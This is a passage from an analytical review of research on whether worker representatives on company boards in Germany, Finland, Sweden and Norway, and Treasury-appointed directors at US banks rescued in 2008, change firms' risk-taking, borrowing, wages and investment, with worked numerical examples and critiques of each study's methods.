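Lenders care about whether a company will fail, so the interest they charge should partly reflect that risk. Companies with worker directors paid less interest per euro of debt, although only one of the estimates is close to statistically significant. The measure is also rough. Its average of 17% in the comparison group is high for a loan rate, probably because the measure divides a year's interest by a debt figure that can change a lot during the year.

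Jäger and colleagues suggest that the companies may pay lower interest because they run safer operations, as workers might prefer, or because they have more property that a lender can seize. Having more property would lower interest even if the company were just as likely to fail. Suppose a borrower of 100 has a 10% chance of failing. If the lender could then recover 40 by selling the company's buildings, its expected loss is 6. If it could recover 60 because the company owns more buildings, its expected loss is 4, so it can charge less. Since these companies did own more fixed assets, the lower interest is weak evidence of caution.

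Borrowing hardly changed, so the study provides no evidence that owners borrowed more to keep money out of wage bargaining, or that lenders offered more credit to companies they thought safer. Something else could have offset either effect, though.

The change in profit depended on the measure. As a share of revenue, operating profit fell by about 5 percentage points, while net income (profit after interest and tax) rose by 7 to 11 points. Operating profit barely changed as a share of assets. The published version finds no effect on profit. These are all average levels, and neither version's main results include how much each company's profit varied from year to year, which would be the most useful measure here.

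Of the study's measures, bankruptcy comes closest to measuring risk directly. The estimated fall of 3.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.5, so the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 8.6 points to a rise of 1.4. This is decent evidence that worker directors do not make small companies much more likely to go bankrupt, but only weak evidence that they make them safer. Closures of all kinds, including mergers, were 3.2 points more common, but that estimate is also uncertain. Five indices of financial strain, built from the companies' accounts, showed no clear change.

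Worker directors might also affect risk by changing whom the board hires and how it pays them. Executives with noble titles, which Jäger and colleagues treat as a mark of social connections, sat on about 6% of management boards in the comparison group, and having worker directors halved that share. This is a small sign that even a minority of worker directors can influence appointments, although a noble title is not a measure of an executive's attitude to risk. The researchers could match fewer than 200 companies to a salary survey, too few to tell whether worker directors change bonuses.

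### The 1976 act: from a third to a half

When parliament passed the 1976 act, people expected it to affect about 650 companies that together employed more than seven million workers. Workers already held a third of the board seats at nearly all of these companies, so studies of the act measure the effect of adding more worker seats.

Benelli and colleagues had predicted safer investments and less debt, but found that codetermination in West Germany had "little, if any, effect on corporate operations and performance". One possible reason is that the chair's casting vote still let shareholders win when they voted together. Another is that the third of the seats workers already held may have given them most of the influence they were going to get.

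Investors seem to have expected more of a change, at least at some companies. Petry, in *The wealth effects of labor representation on the board*, studied share prices between late 1975 and March 1976, when parliament passed the act. The method compares each share's movement on days with news about the law to what the rest of the market would lead one to expect:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement

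If the market rises by 1% and a share that normally moves with it rises by only 0.2%, the abnormal return is −0.8%. Petry grouped companies by how many worker directors investors could expect them to add. A company with more than 20,000 employees and a board of 15, including five workers, would have to add five worker directors to reach the required ten on a board of 20. A smaller company with a board of 12 would only have to go from four worker directors to six.

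Only companies that had to add five or more worker directors had negative abnormal returns. Their losses reach about 1.5% in the version of the study published in 2018. The pattern is consistent with worker directors costing shareholders money, but the choice of dates is a weakness. News of a law leaks out during months of negotiation, so prices may have moved before the dates the study uses. The law also affected many large companies at once, so any other news about large companies on the same days would look like an effect of the law. Petry's statistical method allows for companies' shares moving together, but it can't remove the effect of unrelated news.

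The study also looks at individual companies that announced changes to their boards between 1998 and 2008. Share prices fell substantially when worker directors joined a board for the first time, and rose by almost as much when they left altogether. Adding more worker directors to a board that already had some made no clear further difference. Petry concludes that the main cost comes from starting to negotiate and coordinate with workers at all. This is hard to reconcile with the 1976 result, in which companies that already had worker directors lost value when they had to take on many more. Companies also tend to gain or lose worker directors when they grow, shrink or reorganise, so investors may have been reacting partly to news of those changes.

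A company's share price can fall because the company has become safer. In the earlier example of a company that owes its lenders 100, a board that switches from the risky plan to the safe one lowers the shareholders' expected payoff from 40 to 20. Lenders gain 30, so the company as a whole is worth 10 more, but shareholders would still sell on the news. Petry's results cover only shares, but bond prices could help to distinguish a switch to a safer plan from a real loss of efficiency, because bondholders would gain only from the switch.

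Other evidence on efficiency is mixed. Petry reports that a 2007 study by Renaud found higher productivity and profits at companies that moved to half worker representation than at those that stayed at a third.

### Steadier payrolls and less steady profits

Udoieva-Wagner and Rapp (2025), in *Board-Level Employee Representation and Risk Sharing Between Shareholders and Employees*, return to the 1976 act to ask how closely a company's labour costs follow its revenue. After the act, labour costs became less responsive to revenue, especially in industries where workers changed jobs often. Operating leverage rose, so shareholders bore more of the uncertainty about sales and workers bore less.

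The finding on labour costs matches the prediction of Kim, Maug and Schneider's insurance theory, and it is the most direct evidence from these law changes that worker seats affect firm risk. It suggests that worker seats increase firm risk, but not that they make boards bolder, since steadier wages are enough to explain the increase. A board worried about the larger swings in profit might even choose safer projects to compensate, and the finding can't show whether boards did so.

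The result also helps explain how Benelli and colleagues could find so little. A company that pays steadier wages may earn more in good years and less in bad ones while its average profit stays the same, so a study of average performance could easily miss the wider swings.

### Finland: a voice with few votes

Finnish workers first gained the right to be represented in their companies' management in 1991, under a law covering companies with at least 150 employees. The law was a compromise between employers, who wanted a flexible system, and the unions and government, who wanted a prescribed one. Each company negotiates its own arrangement with its workers, most often an advisory council. If they can't agree, workers get 20% of the seats on the board or in the management group, and the company chooses which. Even then, worker representatives have no say in hiring, dismissing or paying top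 managers, which are some of the board's main ways of influencing risk.

*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compares companies that had more than 150 employees before the law with smaller ones, before and after it took effect. The two groups had followed parallel trends before the law. In a 1992 survey, about 81% of companies with 150 to 199 employees had set up representation or were planning to. Some would have had it anyway, and the researchers calculate that about half had it because of the law.

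The law's clearest effect was on layoffs. During a serious recession in Finland, it reduced the share of workers who left their company for unemployment or other non-employment each year by about 2 percentage points, or 14%. Some companies later grew or shrank across the 150-employee line, and correcting for that raises the estimate to as much as 6 points. Output per worker rose by about 7%, and pay rose slightly. The average profit margin did not change, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a large effect.

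Workers achieved this without any formal power over layoffs. Harju and colleagues suggest that the law improved communication, so that workers could tell when the company's troubles were real. Managers and staff may then have found other ways to save money. The researchers found no sign that the larger companies had simply been less exposed to the recession, but they warn that the effect on layoffs may be specific to bad times.

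Keeping workers on in a recession ought to make profits more sensitive to falling sales, as in Germany, though higher output per worker may have covered some of the cost. The study's closest measure of risk is company survival. Companies covered by the law were slightly more likely to survive, but most of the estimates are too imprecise to be conclusive. The profit results, like those in the 1994 German study, measure the average margin, not how much it varied. The Finnish evidence therefore shows that worker representation can protect jobs without an obvious cost to the company, but not whether it changes which risks a board accepts.

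### Do works councils and minority seats explain the small effects?

These studies may have found little because German workers already have works councils, and the same people often sit on both the council and the board. Adding a board seat might then change almost nothing. Worker directors might have much larger effects in a country without works councils, such as the United States.

Jäger and colleagues test this by dividing companies according to how common works councils are in their industry. If councils were hiding the effect of board seats, the effect should be larger where councils are rarer. Instead, worker directors raised the pay premium by 3% to 4% in industries with many councils and lowered it slightly in the others, though neither result is clear. Councils and board seats seem, if anything, to strengthen each other.

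This answers only part of the objection. The researchers ran the test for wages but not for investment, debt or bankruptcy. Even in the industries where councils were rarer, an average of 57% of workplaces had one (compared with 84% in the others), so the test can't show what board seats would do where there are no councils. The Finnish evidence helps a little, because Finland's shop-floor representatives are much weaker than German works councils. Harju and colleagues found that extending shop-floor representation to smaller Finnish companies in 2008 had limited effects, which makes it less likely that this older system had masked a large effect of the 1991 law.

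The other half of the objection is that shareholders can always outvote a minority of worker directors. Jäger and colleagues largely agree. They point out that shareholders keep the deciding vote even on boards with equal numbers, and that a minority is likely to have real authority only over matters that owners don't care much about. They doubt that owners care so little about wages, and owners surely care about a large acquisition or a risky new product. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), a review of the wider evidence by Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer, likewise finds that the effects on companies and workers are zero or small and positive. It gives the weak authority that existing laws confer as one reason.

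If weak authority is the reason, the effects should grow as workers get closer to half the votes. The 1976 act offers some support for this, since share prices fell only at the companies that had to add the most worker directors, and operating leverage rose after workers' share of board seats went from a third to a half. The 1994 reform produced no clear change in bankruptcy or borrowing, but it involved minority seats at mostly small, unlisted companies, so its results are a poor guide to the effect of giving workers half the seats at a large company.

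## Worker directors: comparing firms just above and below the size limits

When a German company grows past 2,000 domestic employees, its workers' share of supervisory board seats rises from a third to half, known as parity representation. Comparing companies just above and just below that limit can show the effect of the extra seats at fairly large companies. Sweden and Norway have similar limits at around 25 and 30 employees respectively, where workers gain a right to their first seats.

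### German companies with more worker directors borrow more

*Employee Representation and Financial Leverage* (Lin, Schmid and Xuan, 2016) studied 103 German companies with between 1,500 and 2,500 domestic employees, using accounts from 2005 to 2013. Debt averaged 52% of these companies' funding and was 11 to 14 percentage points higher just above the limit of 2,000 domestic employees than just below it. The jump was about as large among companies within 100 employees of the limit, though that comparison used only 62 annual observations. The paper found no jump at 1,000, 1,500, 2,500 or 3,000 employees, nor at 2,000 employees worldwide, a number with no legal significance.

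They also compared 203 listed companies before and after the 1976 act. Debt rose by about 5 points more at companies that had to introduce parity representation than at companies of similar size that did not. The two groups' debt had moved in parallel before the law. Both comparisons show an effect in the same direction, which is reassuring because they have different weaknesses, but the estimated sizes differ.

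More debt can mean that owners are borrowing to leave less money for workers to bargain over, or that lenders trust the company more. Lin and colleagues favour the second explanation. Banks and workers both receive fixed payments while the company survives, and both lose if it fails, so worker directors who try to protect jobs may unintentionally protect the bank's loan too.

If that is right, worker directors should matter less where a bank already has a say as a shareholder. At companies with no bank shareholder, parity representation was associated with 15 points more debt. At companies with one, the difference was only 3 points. A tax reform announced in late 1999 provides another test, because it let German banks sell their shareholdings without paying capital gains tax, and many did. Among 62 listed companies that had a German bank as a shareholder before the reform, those without parity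 representation cut their debt by about 7 points afterward, while those with it hardly changed theirs.

Companies with parity representation also borrowed on better terms. In a sample of 253 large bank loans to 61 companies, they paid 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points less interest, and their loans ran somewhat longer and had fewer covenants, which are conditions on how the borrower may behave. This counts against the wage-bargaining explanation, since lenders would normally charge more to a company that was taking on a lot of debt. But the comparison includes companies of every size, because too few near the limit had such loans. Big companies often borrow more cheaply for other reasons, and adjusting for size may not remove all of the difference.

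### Weaker evidence that the businesses are safer

Lin and colleagues also looked for signs that lenders were right to place more trust in companies with parity representation. Near the size limit, these companies had steadier cash flows and profits over three years, and their firm-specific share volatility was about 15% lower. They made fewer takeovers, and investors reacted more favourably to the ones they made.

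These results would be the most direct evidence that worker directors reduce firm risk, but they rest on very few companies. The results on profits come from 57 companies, those on volatility from 30, and the main result on investors' reactions from 16. For profits and volatility, the researchers fitted a flexible curve on each side of the limit, with eight terms in all, plus adjustments for industry and year. With so few companies, one or two unusual ones near the limit can bend such a curve and create an apparent jump there. The takeover estimate implies that parity representation reduced the number of takeovers by about 80%, which is suspiciously large.

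The volatility result also holds debt constant, which leaves out any risk that the extra borrowing creates. A simple formula shows how much that could be:

swing in shareholders' wealth = swing in the value of the business ÷ (1 − debt share)

With a debt share of 52%, a 1% change in the value of the business changes shareholders' wealth by 2.1%. With a debt share of 63%, the change is 2.7%, nearly a third more, which would more than cancel a 15% fall in volatility. The calculation is rough because the debt shares use accounting values, not market values, and debt had no clear relation to volatility within this small sample. Still, a board could run a steadier business with more debt and leave shareholders with as much risk as before.

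### Moving risk off workers is different from reducing it

Kim and colleagues tested their insurance theory on data from German workplaces. They examined what happened to jobs when an industry got into trouble. In their 2013 draft, which covers 1990 to 2008, they defined this as other companies in the industry cutting their workforces by at least 5% and not hiring again the next year.

Parity representation protected skilled manual workers and office staff from layoffs in these downturns, but not unskilled manual workers. The researchers suggest this is because unskilled workers had no one on the board to speak for them. Among the companies that published their worker directors' occupations in 2008, they found no director who was an unskilled manual worker. The election rules favour other employees by reserving seats for union representatives and middle managers. Worker directors therefore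 seem to protect employees like themselves rather than the whole workforce.

The protected workers accepted wages about 3.3% lower in exchange for job security. This fits insurance better than bargaining power alone, which should have raised wages. In the 2013 draft, wages were about 3.5% lower overall and 4.3% lower in counties with above-median unemployment, where losing a job is likely to hurt more. Parity representation gave little extra protection against wage cuts, probably because industry-wide agreements already prevented them at most companies.

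Parity representation shifted risk from skilled workers to shareholders. Companies with parity representation had higher operating leverage and sold more major assets in downturns. In the draft, their profits and share values also fell further when the industry did badly. Profits recovered strongly after the asset sales, so worker directors do not seem to have blocked useful restructuring. It is less certain whether shareholders received enough in return for the added risk. The draft estimates that average return on assets was 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points lower at companies with parity representation, while the 2017 version concludes that shareholders were no better or worse off.

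The job-guarantee example from the theory section shows why this is not a reduction in total risk. After paying its non-wage costs, that company had 160 to divide between workers and shareholders in a good year and 110 in a bad one. The table shows how much each group's income changed between the two years. It also includes a steadier business that would have 150 in a good year and 120 in a bad one.

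| | Change in payroll | Change in profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs in bad years | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Jobs guaranteed | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Jobs guaranteed, steadier business | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Guaranteeing jobs moves 30 of the 50 units of risk from workers to shareholders without changing the total. Only a change in the business itself reduces the total. Even then, profits vary more than they did under layoffs (30 against 20), so the best measure of total risk would be how much a company's earnings before wages vary.

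If these companies guarantee jobs and still have steadier profits, as Lin and colleagues report, their underlying business must be much steadier than that of their competitors. Both sets of findings could be true, since a company might have steady profits in ordinary years and suffer badly in an industry slump. But there is better evidence that risk shifts to shareholders. Udoieva-Wagner and Rapp found the same rise in operating leverage after the 1976 act, while the evidence for steadier profits comes from only 57 companies.

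### Keener to expand, slower to close

Worker directors gain from growth and lose from closures, so their influence on a company's investment may depend on whether it is growing or shrinking. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Employee Board Representation and Capital Investment*, used the 2,000-employee limit to study how strongly companies' investment responds to their opportunities. Parity representation made investment respond more in growing companies and less in shrinking ones. The weaker response in shrinking companies suggests that worker directors resist closing or selling parts of the business. This resistance was greater in companies that depend heavily on labour.

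In companies with riskier operations, worker directors pushed less for growth and resisted closure more strongly. They apparently become more protective of jobs when those jobs are at greater risk.

This kind of caution can make a company take more risk. Suppose it can sell a struggling plant for 40 today. If it keeps the plant open, there is a 30% chance that the plant will recover and be worth 100, and a 70% chance that it will be worth nothing. Keeping the plant open is therefore much riskier than selling it, and worth only 30 on average. But selling would end the workers' jobs immediately, so a worker director who would vote against a risky new factory might well vote to keep the plant open.

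The findings also help explain why studies of average investment disagree. If worker directors raise investment in some companies and keep others from cutting it, the average effect depends on how many companies of each kind are studied and on the state of the economy at the time.

### Executive pay

Boards also affect risk through executives' pay. Stock options give an executive a large reward if the share price rises and no matching loss if it falls, so they are worth more when the price is more volatile. Worker directors who want a safe company would likely oppose them.

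Bigus, Grahn and Kieslich, in *Codetermination and CEO compensation*, examined the pay of chief executives at 111 large listed German companies from 2015 to 2022. They scored each company on the workers' share of board seats, the workers' share of seats on the pay committee, and whether the deputy chair was a worker director. Companies with higher scores were more likely to defer part of the chief executive's bonus, typically until after a three-year performance period.

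The researchers found no significant link between worker directors and stock options in their main analysis. Some of their other measures, such as the workers' share of the pay committee alone, were associated with fewer options. But those links disappeared when the researchers accounted for the fact that several years of data from one company are not independent. Only about 11% of the companies granted options, so worker directors had few to oppose.

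Unlike the studies at the size limit, this one is correlational. Companies with more worker directors tend to be larger, and large companies may defer bonuses for other reasons. The researchers adjust for size but acknowledge that they cannot prove causation. Deferral also doesn't obviously reduce risk. About 60% of the deferred bonuses depended mainly on the share price or total shareholder return, so executives still had reason to take gambles that would pay off within a few years.

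### Less debt at small Swedish companies

In Sweden, workers at companies with more than 25 employees have a right to two board seats, though never a majority. The local union decides whether to use this right. *When Employees have their Say on Capital Structure* (Gutiérrez-Urtiaga, Martínez and Vazquez) compares small private companies on either side of this limit from 2000 to 2018.

Companies above the limit had less bank debt relative to equity. They also paid less interest and had pledged fewer assets to lenders, so the lower ratio reflected less borrowing and not just more equity. Pay per employee was about 2% higher.

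The estimated fall in debt gets smaller as the comparison gets closer to the limit:

| Distance from the limit | Annual observations | Fall in debt relative to equity | Clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 employees | 170,188 | 21% | Yes |
| Up to 5 employees | 74,073 | 16% | Borderline |
| 1 employee | 14,415 | 7% | No |

This pattern is worrying because companies closest to the limit should be the most alike. The smallest estimate directly compares companies just above and below the limit, while the larger ones depend on fitted curves. Bank debt was also spread very unevenly. The typical company in the sample had almost none, and a minority of heavy borrowers pulled the average up to about 1.4 times equity, so a change among that minority could produce the whole result.

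The data do not show which companies had worker directors. If many unions never used their right, the effect on companies that gained worker directors would be larger than the estimates.

Worker directors at these companies can almost never win a vote, because the boards have one to four members and the owners usually sit on them. Gutiérrez-Urtiaga and colleagues therefore argue that workers gain influence from information, since a director who sees the accounts can tell the union how much the company can afford. They find a clear fall in debt only at companies that are hard to judge from outside, either because they are growing fast or because their accounts rely heavily on estimates. The fall was also confined to companies short of cash, where debt most endangers jobs.

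### Can one explanation cover both countries?

Differences in worker directors' voting power might explain why debt rose in Germany and fell in Sweden. Workers in both countries want their company to survive. German worker directors with half the seats can push for a safer business, and lenders then offer it more credit on better terms. Swedish worker directors have too few votes to change the business, so they can only use what they learn to press for lower debt, or for higher pay that leaves the company less able to carry debt.

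This explanation holds only if the German companies were safer overall despite their extra borrowing. Otherwise, directors who feared bankruptcy would have accepted a greater risk of it. The lower interest rates suggest that lenders thought these companies were safer, but Lin and colleagues did not measure how often companies failed. The Swedish study did not test whether the businesses themselves became riskier or safer.

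The two studies also measure debt differently. The German study counts nearly all liabilities, while the Swedish study counts only loans from banks and similar lenders. They also compare companies of different sizes, with around 2,000 employees in the German study and around 25 in the Swedish one. The 1994 German reform also concerned minority seats at mostly small companies, and it barely changed borrowing, so minority seats do not always reduce debt.

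An explanation that predicts more debt when workers are strong and less when they are weak can fit almost any result. To test it, researchers would need to track company failures, loan terms and how much earnings before wages vary in both countries.

### Norwegian workers' earnings are safer, but probably for other reasons

Norwegian workers can demand one board seat at companies with 30 to 50 employees, and up to a third of the seats at companies with 50 to 200. Above 200 employees, worker directors are normally compulsory. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) uses four research designs with data from 2004 to 2014, and shows that the estimated effect on workers' risk depends on which companies are compared.

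The first comparison was among people who changed jobs. Workers who moved to a company with worker directors gained about 4% in hourly pay compared with former colleagues who moved to a company without them. Workers who moved the other way lost about 3%.

The second design measured the risk to workers' earnings. When a company's value added fell by 10%, the hourly wages of long-serving workers fell by 0.9% if the company had no worker directors and by 0.2% if it had them. Taken alone, this result looks like the insurance that Kim and colleagues describe.

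But companies with worker directors also tend to be larger and more unionised, and such companies protect their workers more anyway. After Blandhol and colleagues adjusted for size and union membership, the difference in how far wages fell shrank from 0.64 to 0.15 percentage points. Further adjustments reduced it to 0.07 points, too small to distinguish from zero. They conclude that workers benefit from working for the kind of company that has worker directors, not from the directors themselves.

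Their third design used the limit at 30 employees, where they found no clear change in wages, investment, fixed assets or the rate at which workers left. This is weak evidence against an effect, because many workers never claim their seat. Crossing the limit raised the share of workers at companies with a worker director by only 8.9 percentage points, from about 8% to 16%, so any effect of having a worker director would appear about eleven times too small. The estimated change in wages was -0.9%, with a margin of error from -2.5% to +0.7%. Dividing by 0.089 turns that range into -28% to +8%. The researchers avoid this conversion because a company's past size may affect wages in other ways, but it gives a rough idea of how wide a range of effects the comparison leaves possible.

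The fourth design, which compares companies that introduced worker directors between 2006 and 2012 with companies that did so later, is more precise. Wages hardly changed, and the estimate rules out a rise of more than about 2.5%. Fixed assets fell by roughly a quarter, the opposite of what Jäger and colleagues found in Germany. Blandhol and colleagues warn against relying on the fixed-asset result, because they tested many outcomes and one was likely to stand out by chance.

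Neither the size-limit comparison nor the adoption comparison tested how wages respond to a company's performance, so the conclusion about earnings risk depends on the adjustments for size and union membership. Those adjustments might remove part of the worker directors' effect, because Norwegian unions help organise the election of worker directors and may work with them.

The Norwegian results also raise the possibility that German companies with parity representation protect jobs because of their size, since the law requires parity only at larger companies. Kim and colleagues partly address this, because their main results on jobs and wages also hold close to the 2,000-employee limit, where companies differ little in size. The two studies may simply describe different things. The German study concerns layoffs at companies where workers hold half the seats, while the Norwegian study mostly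 concerns the wages of people who kept their jobs, at companies where workers hold a third of the seats or fewer.

### How companies avoid the limits

Petry objects that companies can stay below a size limit on purpose. If the owners who most enjoy taking risks are also the most eager to avoid worker directors, their companies would gather just below the limit. Companies just above it would then look more cautious even if worker directors had no effect on risk-taking.

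If many companies held down their headcount to avoid worker directors, they would cluster just under the limit. None of the studies in Germany, Sweden or Norway that tested for such a cluster found one. Lin and colleagues add that a growing company can only delay parity representation, so it gains little by holding back growth. They also repeated their analysis for fast-growing industries, where it is harder to control headcount precisely, and found jumps in debt of 13 to 19 points. These checks make large-scale manipulation unlikely, although a test on a modest number of companies could miss a few that managed their size.

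Companies can also avoid worker directors in ways that leave no such cluster. A German company can become a Societas Europaea, a European legal form in which owners and workers negotiate over board seats. If it converts before reaching a limit, it can grow past that limit without adding worker directors. Bigus and colleagues report that 14 of the 40 companies in Germany's leading share index have this form, and that three, Deutsche Wohnen, Vonovia and Zalando, use it to avoid parity representation. Other companies fail to comply with the law. Of the 66 companies in the sample that should have had parity representation, nine had fewer worker directors than required.

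Such avoidance probably explains little of the debt result, because about 95% of the observations in Lin and colleagues' sample matched what the law requires.

The limit also doesn't compare worker directors with none, since the one-third rule applies below it. But Bigus and colleagues cite evidence that more than half of the companies covered by that rule escape it, so the comparison group is a mixture. Suppose half of the companies below the limit have no worker directors and the other half have a third, and that the measured jump in debt is 12 points. Then

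12 = effect of going from a third to half + ½ × effect of going from none to a third

The first seats might have no effect and the later ones might add 12 points, or the first might add 12 points and the later ones 6. Comparing firms just above and below the German size limit cannot distinguish these cases, so it cannot show whether workers need half the seats to have an effect.

### The studies side by side

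"Strength" in the table refers to how well the study isolates the effect of worker directors on the measure shown.

| Study | Seats compared | Risk measure | Result with more worker seats | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | A third or fewer, against half | Debt share | Higher | Fairly strong: the size limit and the 1976 act agree on direction |
| Lin and colleagues | A third or fewer, against half | Variation in profits and share price | Lower | Weak: 57 and 30 companies |
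| Kim and colleagues | Less than half, against half | Layoffs in downturns | Lower for skilled workers only | Moderate: industry downturns, checked at the size limit |
| Kim and colleagues | Less than half, against half | Operating leverage | Higher | Moderate: evidence from the 1976 act agrees |
| Jin and colleagues | A third or fewer, against half | Response of investment to opportunities | Stronger in growth, weaker in decline | Moderate: size limit, but an indirect measure of risk |
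| Bigus and colleagues | From none to half | Use of stock options | No clear difference | Weak: correlational |
| Gutiérrez-Urtiaga and colleagues | None, against a right to two seats | Bank debt relative to equity | Lower | Fairly weak: the estimate shrinks near the limit |
| Blandhol and colleagues | None, against at least one seat | Response of wages to the company's fortunes | Little difference after adjusting for size and unions | Moderate: depends on the adjustments |
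| Blandhol and colleagues | None, against a right to one seat | Investment and fixed assets | No clear difference at the limit | Weak: few workers claimed the seat |

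## Bank directors appointed by governments and regulators

Governments and regulators often appoint directors to a bank's board only after the bank gets into trouble. Their effect is hard to measure because a troubled bank usually changes a lot whoever its directors are. The best evidence comes from the US bank rescue of 2008, in which the Treasury could appoint directors at banks that fell behind on their payments to it. Researchers can study how banks behaved as they came close to giving the Treasury that right, and what happened at the few that received appointees.

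### The six-payment rule

The US Treasury put almost $205 billion into 707 banks between October 2008 and December 2009, according to *Capital Purchase Program* (2013), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In return it mostly received preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend and ranks ahead of ordinary shares. Banks owed the dividend every quarter, at 5% a year for the first five years and 9% after that.

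A bank could skip a payment without breaking its contract, but the consequences grew as it missed more. After one missed payment, the bank could not pay dividends to its ordinary shareholders. After three, the Treasury monitored it more closely. After five, the Treasury could ask to send a non-voting observer, and the bank could refuse. After six, the Treasury could appoint up to two directors with full voting rights. At most banks, it kept that right until the bank had paid everything it owed.

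The Treasury had reason to worry about risk-shifting. A bank rescued once may expect another rescue, and earlier research had found that banks in the program made riskier loans after receiving the money.

As an owner of preferred stock, the Treasury was an investor, so its appointees did not hold purely non-shareholder seats. But it had more in common with a lender than with an ordinary shareholder. In the earlier example of a company choosing between a safe and a risky plan, suppose that the company is a bank, that it owes its depositors 90, and that the Treasury has a claim to the next 10. The safe plan pays the Treasury its 10. The risky plan pays it either 10 or nothing, so 5 on average, while doubling what ordinary shareholders can expect. The Treasury should therefore prefer the safe plan. (It also received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, so it had some interest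 in a higher share price.)

Treasury's *Frequently Asked Questions Capital Purchase Program (CPP)* explains, however, that the appointees were not government employees, did not represent the Treasury, and owed shareholders the same duties as any other director. They could not make the bank pay its dividends. The Treasury used executive search firms to find candidates, and the bank paid the appointees. *SNL Report*, a 2013 article by the financial journalists Tor and Stovall, says that most had worked in banking for more than 20 years. In practice they were much like independent directors, except that shareholders had not chosen them.

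### Banks tried to avoid the sixth missed payment

In *The Carrot and the Stick*, Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues (2024) asked whether banks changed their behaviour to keep these directors out. If they did, fewer banks than expected should have gone from five missed payments to six.

*The Carrot and the Stick*, a 2023 summary of the study by Pezone, one of its four researchers, reports results for 572 banks, 195 of which missed at least one payment. For each number of missed payments, the researchers counted the banks with that number in each quarter and added up the counts across quarters. The total was 3.4% lower for five missed payments than for four, but 24% lower for six than for five.

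The researchers also measured how the number of missed payments changed from one quarter to the next. A bank that misses another payment adds one to its total, a bank that pays on time adds nothing, and a bank that pays off old debts lowers its total. The November 2021 draft by Mücke and colleagues gives these averages:

| Payments already missed | Average change by the next quarter |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | +0.77 to +0.80 |
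| 4 | +0.64 |
| 5 | +0.42 |
| 6 | +0.77 |

They explain the pattern with a simple model. A chief executive enjoys running the bank without outside interference and has to work to find the cash for each dividend. The closer the bank is to six missed payments, the more the chief executive loses by missing another, so the harder he or she works to find the money. Once the bank has missed six, a single payment no longer keeps appointed directors off the board, and the chief executive stops making the extra effort.

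The researchers wanted to know whether banks would take steps to avoid the appointees, so the cluster of banks just below the size limit is their finding. A cluster like this would have been a flaw in the studies of worker directors.

Differences in the banks' health don't seem to explain the dip at five missed payments, which remained after the researchers adjusted for size, profits, bad loans and capital. GAO notes that regulators may forbid weak banks to pay dividends, so some banks had no choice about missing payments. But regulators had no obvious reason to relax just after the fifth missed payment and become strict again after the sixth.

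The threat of appointed directors explains the pattern better than the observers do, although observers are also a possible explanation because the Treasury could first send them after five missed payments. Tor and Stovall counted 48 banks that accepted an observer and 12 that refused. Observers could keep attending after the sixth missed payment unless the Treasury appointed directors, which it rarely did, yet banks went back to missing payments anyway.

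The threat had limits. In all, 162 banks still reached six missed payments, many of them presumably because they didn't have the money.

### Did the threat make banks safer?

A bank can pay its dividend without taking less risk. The payment reduces the bank's capital. The bank might have found the money by collecting its loans more carefully, but it might also have cut useful lending or made a risky investment that happened to succeed.

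More informative evidence comes from 2013, when the Treasury announced that it would stop appointing directors. Pezone reports that banks with fewer than six missed payments then let their capital ratios fall. The researchers conclude that these banks had been holding extra capital so that they could keep paying the Treasury even after a bad quarter. If they are right, the threat of appointed directors made banks hold a larger cushion against losses, which is a real reduction in risk.

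This is the study's best evidence that the possibility of an appointment restrained banks, but it has weaknesses. The economy was recovering by 2013, and banks had other reasons to hold less capital. The threat had also been fading for some time, and the announcement did not end it completely. DS News reported a complaint by the rescue's special inspector general that the Treasury had rarely used its right to appoint directors and seemed to be giving it up. Yet the online appendix by Mücke and colleagues lists two appointments at Central Bancorp in February 2014, after the announcement.

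The study also looked at what happened after Citigroup's chief executive, Vikram Pandit, lost his job. In 2009 Citigroup asked the Treasury to exchange some of its Citigroup preferred stock for ordinary shares, and agreed to have a majority of independent directors. Six new directors joined. The Treasury did not formally choose them, but bank regulators were closely involved. One of the six, Michael O'Neill, became chairman in 2012 and forced Pandit out that October.

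Mücke and colleagues suggest that this frightened chief executives at other banks where the Treasury could appoint directors. A bank could end the Treasury's right to appoint directors by buying back its investment. Only two of these banks did so in the two years before Pandit left, but 15 did in the two years from his departure.

| Banks buying back the Treasury's investment, per quarter | Before | After | Change |
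|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury could appoint directors | 0.25 | 1.875 | +1.625 |
| Treasury could not | 10.625 | 6.875 | −3.75 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is 5.375 more exits per quarter, but about 70% of it comes from a slowdown among banks that faced no threat. Those banks probably bought back fewer investments because fewer of them were left in the program. The rise from two to 15 exits among weak banks is still striking, though these banks were also getting healthier and finding it easier to raise money.

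Investors seem to have welcomed the threat of Treasury-appointed directors. When the Treasury made its first appointments, in July 2011, shares in other banks that had missed at least one payment rose about 3% to 4% more over three days than shares in banks that had missed none. The online appendix reports this result from 94 banks, 23 of which had missed a payment. The result suggests that shareholders expected better management, but it is poor evidence of lower risk, because shareholders can also gain from risk-shifting.

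### What happened at the banks that received directors

The Treasury appointed directors at only 16 of the 162 banks where it had the right to. It named 26 people in all, at least ten of whom sat on their bank's audit committee, which checks the accounts.

To estimate the appointees' effect, the researchers compared each bank that had them with up to four banks in the program that did not. They matched banks with similar revenue, capital and loan-to-deposit ratios, and compared listed banks only with listed banks and unlisted only with unlisted. They excluded four of the 16 banks with appointees because data were missing or no other bank was similar enough. In the November 2021 draft, that left 12 banks with appointees and 44 without. The table shows how much more the banks with appointees changed than the others, using data from up to four years before and after the appointment.

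| Outcome | Difference in change | Clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad loans as a share of all loans | 3.4 percentage points lower | Yes |
| Profit as a share of assets | 1.1 points higher | Yes |
| Profit as a share of shareholders' money | 14 points higher | Yes |
| Capital as a share of risk-adjusted assets | 0.3 points higher | No |
| Unusual accounting for expected loan losses | 0.75 standard deviations lower | Yes |
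| Chief executive's total pay | About 25% lower | Yes |
| Chance that the chief executive left in a given year | 1 point lower | No |

The fall in bad loans is large relative to their share of all loans, which was about 7.5% at the banks that received appointees. But it is probably weak evidence of how cautiously those banks made new loans. Bad loans began to fall within a year of the appointments, too soon for new lending to matter much, so most of the improvement must have come from collecting, selling or writing off old loans.

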